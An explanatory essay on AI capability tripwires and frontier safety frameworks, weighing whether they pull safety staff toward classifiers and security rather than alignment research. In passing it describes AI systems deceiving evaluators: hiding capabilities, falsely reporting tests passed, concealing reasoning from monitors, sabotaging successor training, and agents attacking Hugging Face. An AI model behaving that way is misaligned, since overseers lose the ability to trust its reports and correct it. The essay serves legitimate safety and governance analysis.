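# Do AI capability tripwires reward deployment safeguards over alignment research?

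## What must a developer do before continuing past an AI tripwire?

An AI capability tripwire is a level of ability that, once a model reaches it, requires the developer to have specified protections in place before continuing to train or release the model. Each tripwire is part of an if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place". At least a dozen AI companies publish sets of these commitments, generally called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its own a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

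Under a tripwire, a developer can continue by default and must stop only if a dangerous capability appears before the protections against it are ready, not merely because a future model might be dangerous. What counts as a protection therefore determines the work a company must finish to continue.

### One commitment, step by step

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through one commitment in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He chose the danger of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still would want to. He cited an estimate from congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from its published genome. A model that could coach anyone through the work would remove that limit.

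The developer starts by choosing which capability will serve as the tripwire, since not every worrying ability warrants one. Karnofsky, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. He also wanted threats that call for difficult protections, because a developer can adopt easy ones straight away. His tripwire is the ability to give a malicious person enough interactive advice to have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He roughly specified a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and said a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10 percent.

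The developer must then test the model. Nobody can run the most informative experiment, which would ask novices with basic equipment to make and release the weapon, and compare those who had access to the model with a control group who didn't. Researchers can substitute a harmless pathogen that poses similar laboratory problems, or have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, which shows where novices most need help. In 2024 most tests were far simpler, often just questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but doing well doesn't show that it would be one. Karnofsky proposed that once models pass the easy tests, developers use "limit evals", the hardest tests they could in principle run, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon.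 If a model does well even on these, he argued, the developer should assume a strong possibility that it has the tripwire capability.

Tests can understate a model's capability if the testers prompt it badly or give it too few tools, and overstate it if the model memorised similar problems in training. Developers can allow for some of this error by leaving a buffer, so that the condition takes effect when the capability seems near.

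The third step is to name the protections, and Karnofsky's example has two. The developer may release the model only in forms that would reliably stop a determined person from getting the dangerous advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain them. The first protection depends on the second, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A "red team" checks the release protections by trying to break through them, and certifies them only if it fails. For the weights, the companies' frameworks rely on guidelines from RAND, a research organisation, about the security needed against different kinds of attacker.

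With both protections in place, the developer can continue. Without them, it should neither deploy nor store the model, which in practice means pausing development when warning signs appear. Anthropic (2023) set out a procedure for pausing in version 1.0 of its RSP. It committed to testing a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods), and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. The tests were meant to trip early, with a sixfold safety buffer. If a test tripped and the next level's containment measures were ready, training would continue. If they weren't ready, Anthropic would pause and check whether the alarm was false. If it was, the company would develop new tests. Otherwise, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If a model had already passed the threshold, the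 company would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each applied stronger safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review with advisers from 30 countries.

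### How the idea spread

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, a year before Karnofsky's primer. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gave five components of a good policy: the observations that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections that would contain the risk, the tests, the response if protections lag behind, and some way for others to check that the developer keeps its word. METR aimed the proposal both at people who wanted a moratorium, since it would require a halt if dangerous capabilities appeared, and at people who thought it too early to worry, since they would lose nothing unless that happened. METR also wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

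Anthropic had published its RSP a week earlier, on 19 September 2023, thanking ARC Evals and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The company borrowed the policy's structure from the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, pairs a range of capabilities with the measures they require. ASL-3, which Anthropic first activated in May 2025, consists of misuse protections and security controls. In 2023 Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, but it promised to do so before training ASL-3 models.

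OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve contain measures against the misuse of deployed models and eleven contain measures to secure the weights, but only eight set conditions for halting development.

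The frameworks are still changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's RSP, five of them released since February 2026, starting with version 3.0. Frameworks began as a voluntary practice, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety practices, credited five of them with fuller frameworks but judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", in part because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

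### What a model could do and what it would do

Karnofsky's example concerns misuse, in which a model helps someone who wants to do harm. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and it can cause harm even when nobody involved is malicious. Anthropic named both dangers in its first RSP and said that models might behave in unintended ways because the methods for steering them are imperfect.

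A developer could meet both halves of Karnofsky's weapons commitment without learning anything about what the model would do on its own. That is not a defect in a commitment about weapons advice, but for other capabilities the model's own behavior matters directly. METR gave the example of a model able to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. Strong security would help by making it harder for a thief or the model itself to take the weights, but METR thought that a developer might need assurance of alignment in the longer run. Karnofsky likewise listed "assurance against rogue AI" as a difficult protection, alongside reliable deployment safety and weight security. He meant a strong plan for preventing, countering or detecting a misaligned model's attempts to gain power, and he called the science behind such plans young.

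The two dangers call for different tests. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's RSP, distinguished them in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). A capability evaluation tests what a model could do if it tried, such as whether it could copy itself to other computers. A safety evaluation tests what a model would actually try to do and when, such as whether it would ever try to talk people out of shutting it down. Hubinger thought careful engineering could make capability evaluations reliable, but he wrote that researchers did not yet know how to do robust safety evaluations and would probably need a way to understand what goes on inside a model.

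A tripwire relies on a capability evaluation. While a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, its inclinations matter little. Once it is strong enough, the developer needs another reason to be confident that it is safe. Some developers now refer to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The practice comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering. A safety case about misuse can rely on how well the safeguards withstand attack. For misalignment, the developer must show either that the model would not try to cause the harm or that the controls around it would prevent it from succeeding. The capability evaluation itself also becomes less reliable at this point because, as Anthropic noted in 2023, a misaligned model might be aware enough to hide its abilities from some tests.

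### Four kinds of safety work

Deployment safeguards are meant to stop users from misusing a model. A typical one is a classifier, a program that screens requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Training a model to refuse requests for weapons advice is also a deployment safeguard, because it is meant to thwart a user. Bengio and colleagues reported that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time, but a developer can at least measure the failure rate and try to lower it.

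Weight security protects a model's parameters against theft. Under its first RSP, for example, Anthropic restricted access to the weights to staff who needed it for their jobs and committed to a programme for detecting insider threats.

Applied alignment work is training and testing to correct misbehaviour observed in a current model. The standard tool is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. If a chatbot flatters its users or invents references, raters can mark those answers down and the developer can check whether the chatbot does this less often.

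Researchers in fundamental alignment study how to give AI systems intended aims, and how to verify that the systems have them, even when the systems are more capable than their overseers. Anthropic gave an example of the kind of result they seek when it announced its RSP. It suggested that ASL-4 might require a developer to use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to show that the model is unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviours. The company described such methods as unsolved research problems.

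Applied and fundamental work can look alike from outside, because both may involve the same researchers training the same models. They differ in whether the method still works when people can no longer judge the model's behaviour. Suppose a coding model reports that its program passed every test when it never ran them. Engineers collect examples and train the model against them, and the rate of false reports they find falls. The model may have stopped making false reports, or it may have learned to make them only where nobody looks. Engineers who understand the code can find out which by checking a sample by hand. They can't do this if the model writes programs that no engineer can follow, and the falling rate alone is consistent with both explanations.

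Correcting the false reports is applied alignment work, while finding a way to tell the two explanations apart without relying on the engineers' understanding of the code is fundamental research. There is already some evidence for the worry. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor that reasoning for problems. Bengio and colleagues described research in which training a model on feedback about its written reasoning could lead it to hide the suspicious steps while still producing the unwanted output, so a developer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the training had succeeded.

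Whether a project is applied or fundamental research depends on its purpose as well as its technique. Researchers who use interpretability to trace a known fault in a current model are doing applied work. An experiment on a small, weak model can be fundamental research if its purpose is to find an oversight method that will work on models more capable than the people who check them.

The people who designed tripwires hoped to encourage alignment research as well as other safety work. METR listed it with information security among the protective measures a developer must succeed at to keep scaling. For the most extreme capabilities, METR thought that adequate protection might require major advances in the basic science of AI safety, and that a developer might commit to pause indefinitely until those advances came. Anthropic claimed that its safety levels "directly" encouraged the company to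 solve the necessary safety problems, because solving them would unlock further scaling. But a company unlocks further scaling by meeting the particular conditions in its framework. If those conditions call for a robust classifier and well-guarded weights, the company has a commercial reason to build the classifier and guard the weights.

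## Why would a tripwire draw safety work towards classifiers and security?

For that commercial reason, critics of tripwires expect managers to assign people who would otherwise have worked on alignment to classifiers and weight security. This could happen even if the managers care a great deal about alignment, because their launch date may depend on the classifier.

The argument claims that meeting the condition is worth a great deal to the company, that the conditions it can meet through effort concern deployment safeguards and weight security, and that it has few people who can do safety work of any kind. If all three claims are true, a company that assigns each researcher to the most valuable task will move people from alignment into gated work, meaning work that helps it meet a condition. The claims are empirical, and each could be true at one company and false at another. The step from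 them to the conclusion is theoretical and comes from the economics of incentives.

### What passing is worth

A company that passes gains the difference between continuing on time and its best alternative, such as pausing, releasing the model to fewer customers or changing the framework. A pause can be very expensive. aysja, a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, quoted a strategy post from inside Anthropic that said a clearly unwarranted pause would have "a huge cost" and damage the company's credibility. aysja thought a long enough pause could kill the company. A developer can avoid pausing by having its protections ready in time, so it has a reason to start on them well before a model reaches the tripwire.

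A company can sometimes avoid both the pause and the work. It can decide that the alarm was false, as Anthropic's 2023 procedure allowed. aysja expected the evidence about a model's danger to be ambiguous, and doubted that a company with so much to lose would stop without unequivocal evidence. A company can also rewrite the condition. *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026), an Anthropic employee's personal account of version 3.0, points out that the company could always revise its policy. It also says the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

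If it is easier to argue a test away or amend a commitment than to meet it, managers have little reason to reassign staff. Two familiar complaints about frameworks are therefore hard to reconcile: that companies will ignore their commitments when they become inconvenient, and that the commitments divert safety staff.

### Conditions that more work can meet

A classifier's developers can attack it, retrain it on the attacks that succeed, and measure the failure rate again. Each round brings the company closer to passing, so a manager can estimate what five more people would achieve. One critic of Anthropic's first policy complained that the company had committed to ASL-3 measures it already knew were possible.

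Suppose a company instead faced an alignment condition, and could continue only after showing that a model far more capable than its staff had the intended aims. Researchers don't know how to show this, and adding five more of them might not change the chance of success within the year. The company might put everyone on the problem anyway, as Hubinger hoped, but it might instead prepare for a long pause or try to change the condition. The critics' argument therefore depends both on how many conditions mention misuse and theft and on whether extra effort makes a visible difference to meeting those conditions.

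A company that writes its own conditions may favour ones it can meet. A commenter on Hubinger's essay worried that developers that put off defining their higher safety levels would seem to be choosing the strongest measures that still let them keep scaling, rather than measures that were clearly sufficient. Hubinger explained the gaps more charitably. He thought that any test written in 2023 of whether developers understood their models would be too easy to game, and he preferred to leave that condition openly blank.

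The claim that staff are scarce is more convincing for classifiers than for security. Engineers who protect a model's weights could come from banks or cloud-computing companies without having studied alignment. People who build classifiers and try to break them have to know how language models behave under attack, which is closer to what many alignment researchers know. Alignment would then lose people mainly to classifier work, though security could still take money from the same budget.

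### Meeting the condition and solving the problem

A commenter on Hubinger's essay disputed Anthropic's claim that its responsible scaling policy (RSP) "directly incentivizes us to solve the necessary safety issues", arguing that "the incentive is to satisfy the conditions in the RSP". The commenter wrote that a company that satisfies those conditions will probably believe it has solved the safety issues, but may be wrong. In the commenter's view, the policy then gives the company no further reason to check its work, so only morality or self-preservation would lead it to do so.

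How much these two incentives differ depends on the danger. If a red team misses a way past a classifier, the company passes despite the flaw, but outsiders may soon find it and embarrass the company into fixing it. Companies can't count on this kind of correction for misalignment, because a model that behaves well only while people are checking could pass every test, and the fault might go unnoticed until it causes harm.

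Anthropic could answer that its policy covered more than misuse, since the policy stated that higher safety levels might require research breakthroughs. The reader had seen this passage but found it too vague, because someone could take it to mean a few months of research when it might mean a decade. It also concerned levels that Anthropic hadn't yet defined. A company has a reason to work towards a future condition only if it expects the condition to arrive and be binding, and a manager with a classifier due this quarter can easily put off the vaguer task.

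The reader's complaint is broader than the argument about staff. If a company passes with a classifier that doesn't work, its testing has failed. The argument about staff applies even if the classifier works perfectly, because the people who built it weren't doing alignment research while they worked on it.

### What researchers can measure

Another comment in the same discussion described a pull that doesn't depend on commercial reward. The writer feared that pressure to produce measurable results quickly would leave safety researchers searching "under the streetlight", where looking is easiest. They would use whatever measurements they already had and put off the hard problem of finding ones that predict whether a system is safe.

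The writer had seen something similar in neuroscience. Researchers can measure reaction times and electrical activity in the brain, so they vary the number of green blocks on a screen, record both, and call the relationship a kind of attention. Many of them admit in private that they have no idea what attention is, but they carry on because the experiments produce numbers for grant applications.

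This is one person's recollection, so it illustrates the danger but doesn't show how common it is. Hubinger replied that he wasn't asking for impossible measurements, and that companies should say explicitly where no trustworthy test existed. His reply addresses the risk of false confidence better than the worry about effort, because a company can say openly that it has no test for a problem and still assign nobody to work on it.

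Researchers may also drift towards tractable problems without any tripwire. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, claimed in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that people in his field mostly work where progress is easiest, though he didn't try to prove it. If he is right, a safety team working mostly on measurable problems isn't evidence that a tripwire influenced its choices. Better evidence would be a change in the mix of work as a tripwire came near, or a difference between companies with stricter and looser conditions.

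### When only one task earns a reward

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, sets out economists' standard model of how rewards for measurable work affect other work. An employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure the results of only one. The worker has limited time and energy, so the more effort they put into one task, the harder it is to put effort into the other. A worker on a flat wage will do some of both, because people don't mind a certain amount of work. If the employer pays a bonus for measured results, the worker shifts effort towards the measured task. If the worker also finds the two tasks equally tiring and equally pleasant, they put no effort into the unrewarded one. A common example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores and who stops encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

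Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the employer may do better to pay no bonus. The conclusion depends on the tasks competing for the worker's attention. If effort on one task made the other easier, a bonus could increase effort on both. They also considered giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one employee, with strong incentives, and the rest to another for a flat wage.

For an AI company, the bonus is permission to continue, and the company is the worker, dividing its staff's time between alignment and the work that earns that permission. The analogy isn't exact, because the company also wrote the conditions for its own bonus, though California can now hold large developers to the frameworks they publish. Giving the two kinds of work to separate teams also helps less than it does in the model. Members of a separate alignment team don't have to choose between tasks, but managers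 still decide how many posts the team gets.

### A company with 100 safety researchers

A worked example makes the trade-off easier to see. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. A company has 100 safety researchers, all of whom would work on alignment if there were no tripwire. It assigns x of them to gated work, which gives it a chance of 1 − e^(−x/20) of passing. The first 20 researchers bring that chance to 63 percent and the next 20 to 86 percent, so each addition helps less than the one before. To the company, passing is worth V and each researcher left on alignment is worth 1. It chooses x to make the following total as large as possible:

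V(1 − e^(−x/20)) + (100 − x)

Moving one more researcher to gated work adds about (V/20)e^(−x/20) to the total by improving the chance of passing, and subtracts 1 because that researcher no longer does alignment work. The company keeps moving people until the gain falls to 1, at x = 20 ln(V/20).

| Value of passing (V) | Researchers on gated work | Researchers left on alignment | Chance of passing |
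|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 50 | 18 | 82 | 59% |
| 200 | 46 | 54 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 78 | 22 | 98% |
| 3,000 | 100 | 0 | 99% |

Between the extremes, each doubling of V moves about 14 more people. The later moves add little safety of any kind. When V rises from 200 to 1,000, the company takes another 32 people off alignment to raise its chance of passing from 90 to 98 percent. It does so because, with a prize worth 1,000, the extra eight percentage points are worth 80 to it, while the alignment work of those 32 people is worth only 32.

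A company that valued alignment more for its own sake would move fewer people. If it counted each alignment researcher as worth 5 instead of 1, it would move 14 people at V = 200 and 46 at V = 1,000. A company would also move fewer people if its commitment were loose. If it could amend the condition at a cost of 40 and continue anyway, passing would be worth only 40 to it, however profitable the model, and it would move 14 people.

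### Larger budgets and other ways out

The example holds the number of researchers at 100, but a defender of tripwires can object that a tripwire changes that number. A company that sees safety research as optional may fund little of it, and managers have a reason to hire once a missing safeguard can delay a release. In the example, the best number of people for gated work doesn't depend on the size of the staff, and everyone else does alignment. Even at V = 1,000, where that number is 78, alignment keeps 100 people if the tripwire adds 78 posts. Alignment loses 48 people if the tripwire adds only 30 posts, and gains people if it adds more than 78.

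This is a serious objection, and theory can't settle it, because the answer depends on how many jobs a real tripwire adds. It also depends on timing. A company that sees a tripwire coming can hire a year ahead, but if a test trips sooner than expected, the company must rely on its existing staff for some months. Some of the new hires may also leave alignment work at universities or nonprofits, which shrinks the rest of the field even if the company's own alignment team stays the same size. Hiring security engineers from other industries doesn't take anyone away from alignment.

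Alignment research also loses less if the move is temporary. If the 46 researchers at V = 200 return to alignment after three months, it loses about 12 person-years of work over the year instead of 46. But they may not return, since attackers keep finding new methods and the next model will need testing too.

Even a company without a tripwire would assign some of the 100 to safeguards, because it has customers and a reputation to protect. If 30 would have worked on misuse and security anyway, the tripwire moves only 16 more into that work at V = 200.

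Some gated work may help alignment directly. For example, a researcher who learns to recognise dangerous requests from a model's internal activity might use the same method to look for deception. Suppose each person on gated work still contributes half as much to alignment as before. At V = 200, the company then moves 60 people instead of 46, because each move takes less away from alignment. Yet alignment loses the equivalent of 30 researchers instead of 46. Someone who measured the damage by counting transfers between teams would wrongly conclude that it had grown.

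Researchers also have some choice about what they work on, and a company that reassigns them against their will may lose them to a competitor. If only 30 of the 100 would agree to move, alignment loses at most 30 people, and at V = 200 the company's chance of passing falls from 90 to 78 percent unless it hires. If 50 would agree, the company can still move all 46 people it wants. It may find volunteers easily, because some safety researchers think misuse is the more urgent danger.

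## What do the written frameworks require on misuse, security and misalignment?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all treat misalignment as a possible source of catastrophe, and their frameworks cover it alongside misuse and theft. But they name more concrete measures against misuse and theft. On misalignment, they mostly promise to assess the risk, describe it, or argue that it is acceptable. A developer can often make that argument by pointing to its monitoring or to the model's limited abilities, without knowing how to give a model the intended aims.

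Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article of 12 November, Zinner (2026) found nothing on the company's policy page newer than an August risk report. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, which it last rewrote in April 2025, and a newer document for regulators. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company is rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

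### Anthropic on weapons and sabotage

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists four capability thresholds and two sets of protections for each. One set is the company's own plan, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. The other contains its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

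The lower of the two weapons thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. For these models, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, controls over which trusted users are exempt from them, red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the safeguards, intelligence about attackers, and "a number of noteworthy security controls". The classifiers have a fixed minimum standard, so engineers can check whether new versions meet it by testing them and the originals against the same attacks.

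The higher weapons threshold concerns novel weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends that the industry do more, including adopting security roughly at the fourth of RAND's five levels, which Anthropic's own plan doesn't include.

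The misalignment threshold covers models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for pursuing goals autonomously and for subterfuge. It must also be plausible that such a model could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to models used inside AI companies, because those models could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety.

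At this threshold, the company plans to publish a report on its models' capabilities and propensities (what they tend to do), its monitoring practices and the overall level of risk. An outsider could check that the report covers each subject, but the plan sets no minimum for monitoring and no limit on how often a model may deceive people.

For the industry, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its models won't carry out such sabotage. At first the argument may be simple and rely heavily on what the models can't do. Later it should draw on some combination of restricted access and code review, tests showing that the models can't commit sabotage unnoticed, monitoring, and evidence that they lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage. Only the last of these is evidence about a model's inclinations, and a developer could make the whole argument without it, at least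 while its models were weak enough.

Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but won't guarantee it, because models may learn to detect and manipulate tests. It gives a similar warning about weapons, where attackers keep adapting, but there it also promises specific protections.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses more kinds of evidence than the policy requires. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that known misalignment would do little expected harm, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undetected. For the last claim, Anthropic draws on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. It considers its controls only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from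 undetected misalignment of this kind. The case therefore depends partly on judging what the models would try to do, even though the policy would have let the company publish a less favourable judgment and carry on.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's fourth threshold concerns models that automate AI research. A company reaches it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI could help to double the pace of progress in AI capabilities.

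By doubling, Anthropic means as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, so a company would have to achieve roughly that in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough. The July revision also excluded cases where other factors slowed research as much as AI tools sped it up, because Anthropic wanted the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. The company admits this has been hard to define.

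The plan for this threshold is longer, and it includes alignment. Anthropic will carry out ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It will also run "systematic alignment assessments", which will use interpretability and include tests in which people try to defeat its auditing methods. Its internal red team must become better at finding ways past the safeguards than all participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. The company will report on all of this, subject to review by at least one outside party.

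The red-teaming commitment requires a specific result. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that the company reached a version of it, for classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, on 6 October 2026. The alignment commitment requires only an assessment, so Anthropic could complete an excellent one, find that a model had dangerous aims, and still meet the commitment.

Anthropic's recommendation for the industry comes closest to an alignment condition. Developers should argue strongly that nobody has trained dangerous goals into their models, deliberately or by accident, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Because models may be doing much of the research behind this argument by the time developers make it, Anthropic wants developers to consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence. But the words "or are otherwise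 unlikely" could let developers rely on containment instead, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet the recommendation unilaterally.

These provisions now matter in practice. Zinner quoted a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already concluded that the July models might plausibly have met the threshold, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Since a company and its reviewer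 can disagree about whether a model has met the threshold, the consequences of meeting it need to be clear.

### How version 3 changed the promise to pause

Until February 2026, the consequence of not having safety measures ready was clearer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If those measures weren't ready, the company had to stop, however fast its competitors were moving.

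That policy also covered misalignment. A model would reach a threshold called AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic would then have to produce an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had mitigated them. Theft of the weights was mostly irrelevant at this threshold, because the main worry was that the model would sabotage the company from inside.

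On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. For this reason, it had promised a report on sabotage risks for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 that day. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

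Anthropic had to make an affirmative case explaining how it had mitigated the risks, but this did not quite require progress on alignment, because monitoring or restricted access might have been enough. The kind of evidence that counts has changed less than the consequence of lacking it. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised not to continue without an adequate case. In version 3.4, the demand for a strong argument is mainly a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic commits to a delay only under certain conditions.

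Anthropic defended the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others trained models with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a model past the AI research threshold. The first applies when Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can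 make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic has such a model and can't show that it is safe, while a competitor with weak safeguards is two months behind. Anthropic doesn't have a secure lead, and its competitors don't all have strong protections, so neither commitment applies and Anthropic is free to continue. Since version 3.1, the policy has also explicitly allowed the company to pause whenever it thinks fit. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that in November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to work on safeguards.

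Some procedural duties remain in such cases. Anthropic has promised to admit when its models pose a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it justifies continuing largely by comparing itself with others, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

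thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a list of complaints about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. One is that the new version abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. He is right about the promise in version 2.2. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, was more sympathetic in its analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about a company's constraints to commitments that nobody would keep, though it feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

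The looser commitment weakens the incentive for staff to do gated work of any kind. But Anthropic still promises its classifiers and security controls whatever competitors do, and it no longer makes that promise about a case on misaligned goals. The reward for alignment work has therefore probably fallen further than the reward for work on classifiers.

### OpenAI's tiers for loss of control

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model at the High level needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, and the 2025 text commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve. That commitment to stop is firmer than any in Anthropic's current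 policy, although OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable protections.

The framework gives examples of how OpenAI might show that misalignment won't lead to severe harm. The company could provide evidence of alignment, such as the model applying human values in unfamiliar settings. It could also show that the model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried, or that oversight would catch the attempt. In 2025, the framework treated several abilities that a misaligned model would need, such as hiding its capabilities or undermining safeguards, only as research topics and set no thresholds for them that required protections.

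OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document for regulators, gives misalignment a more formal place. It covers "loss of control", the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation. OpenAI divides the first three of these risks into tiers according to what a model can do:

- In the second weapons tier, a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
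- In the top cyber tier, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
- In the second loss-of-control tier, a model works about as well as an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by people or programs that monitor its written reasoning.
- In the top loss-of-control tier, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is escaping human control.

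The loss-of-control tiers are fairly concrete, but OpenAI calls them "exploratory" except where they concern AI improving itself. They also classify models by ability, so a model that could evade monitoring belongs in the same tier whether it would never do so or is waiting for an opportunity.

For every type of danger, if the risk that remains after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI won't deploy the model until it has reduced the risk further. Its framework doesn't give a number for "acceptable" risk of loss of control. It has no separate list of protections for misaligned models or for weapons. The tools it mentions for deciding whether more protection is necessary include classifiers, automated detection, human review and expert advice. The security chapter is more detailed and lists encryption of the weights, approval by more than one person, logging, staff screening, and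 tests by outside attackers.

A developer could satisfy the condition in the lowest loss-of-control tier by showing that the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm. This argument fails in the higher tiers. Monitoring also becomes a weak safeguard there, because a model reaches the second tier partly by being able to evade monitoring. OpenAI would need some other reason for confidence, such as strict containment or evidence of the model's aims, and the document doesn't specify which.

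The framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internal use where a model might get around oversight. This scope matters because a misaligned model could do a good deal of damage inside the company before any release.

OpenAI has since described broader protections. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, it based its safeguards on monitoring, alignment and security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The new monitoring requires about 20 percent extra computing, according to Constantin. For alignment, OpenAI is adding controls during training to discourage deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described using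 both alignment tests and close monitoring for models in internal use. These are descriptions of practice, which will have more force if the rewritten Preparedness Framework makes the protections conditions.

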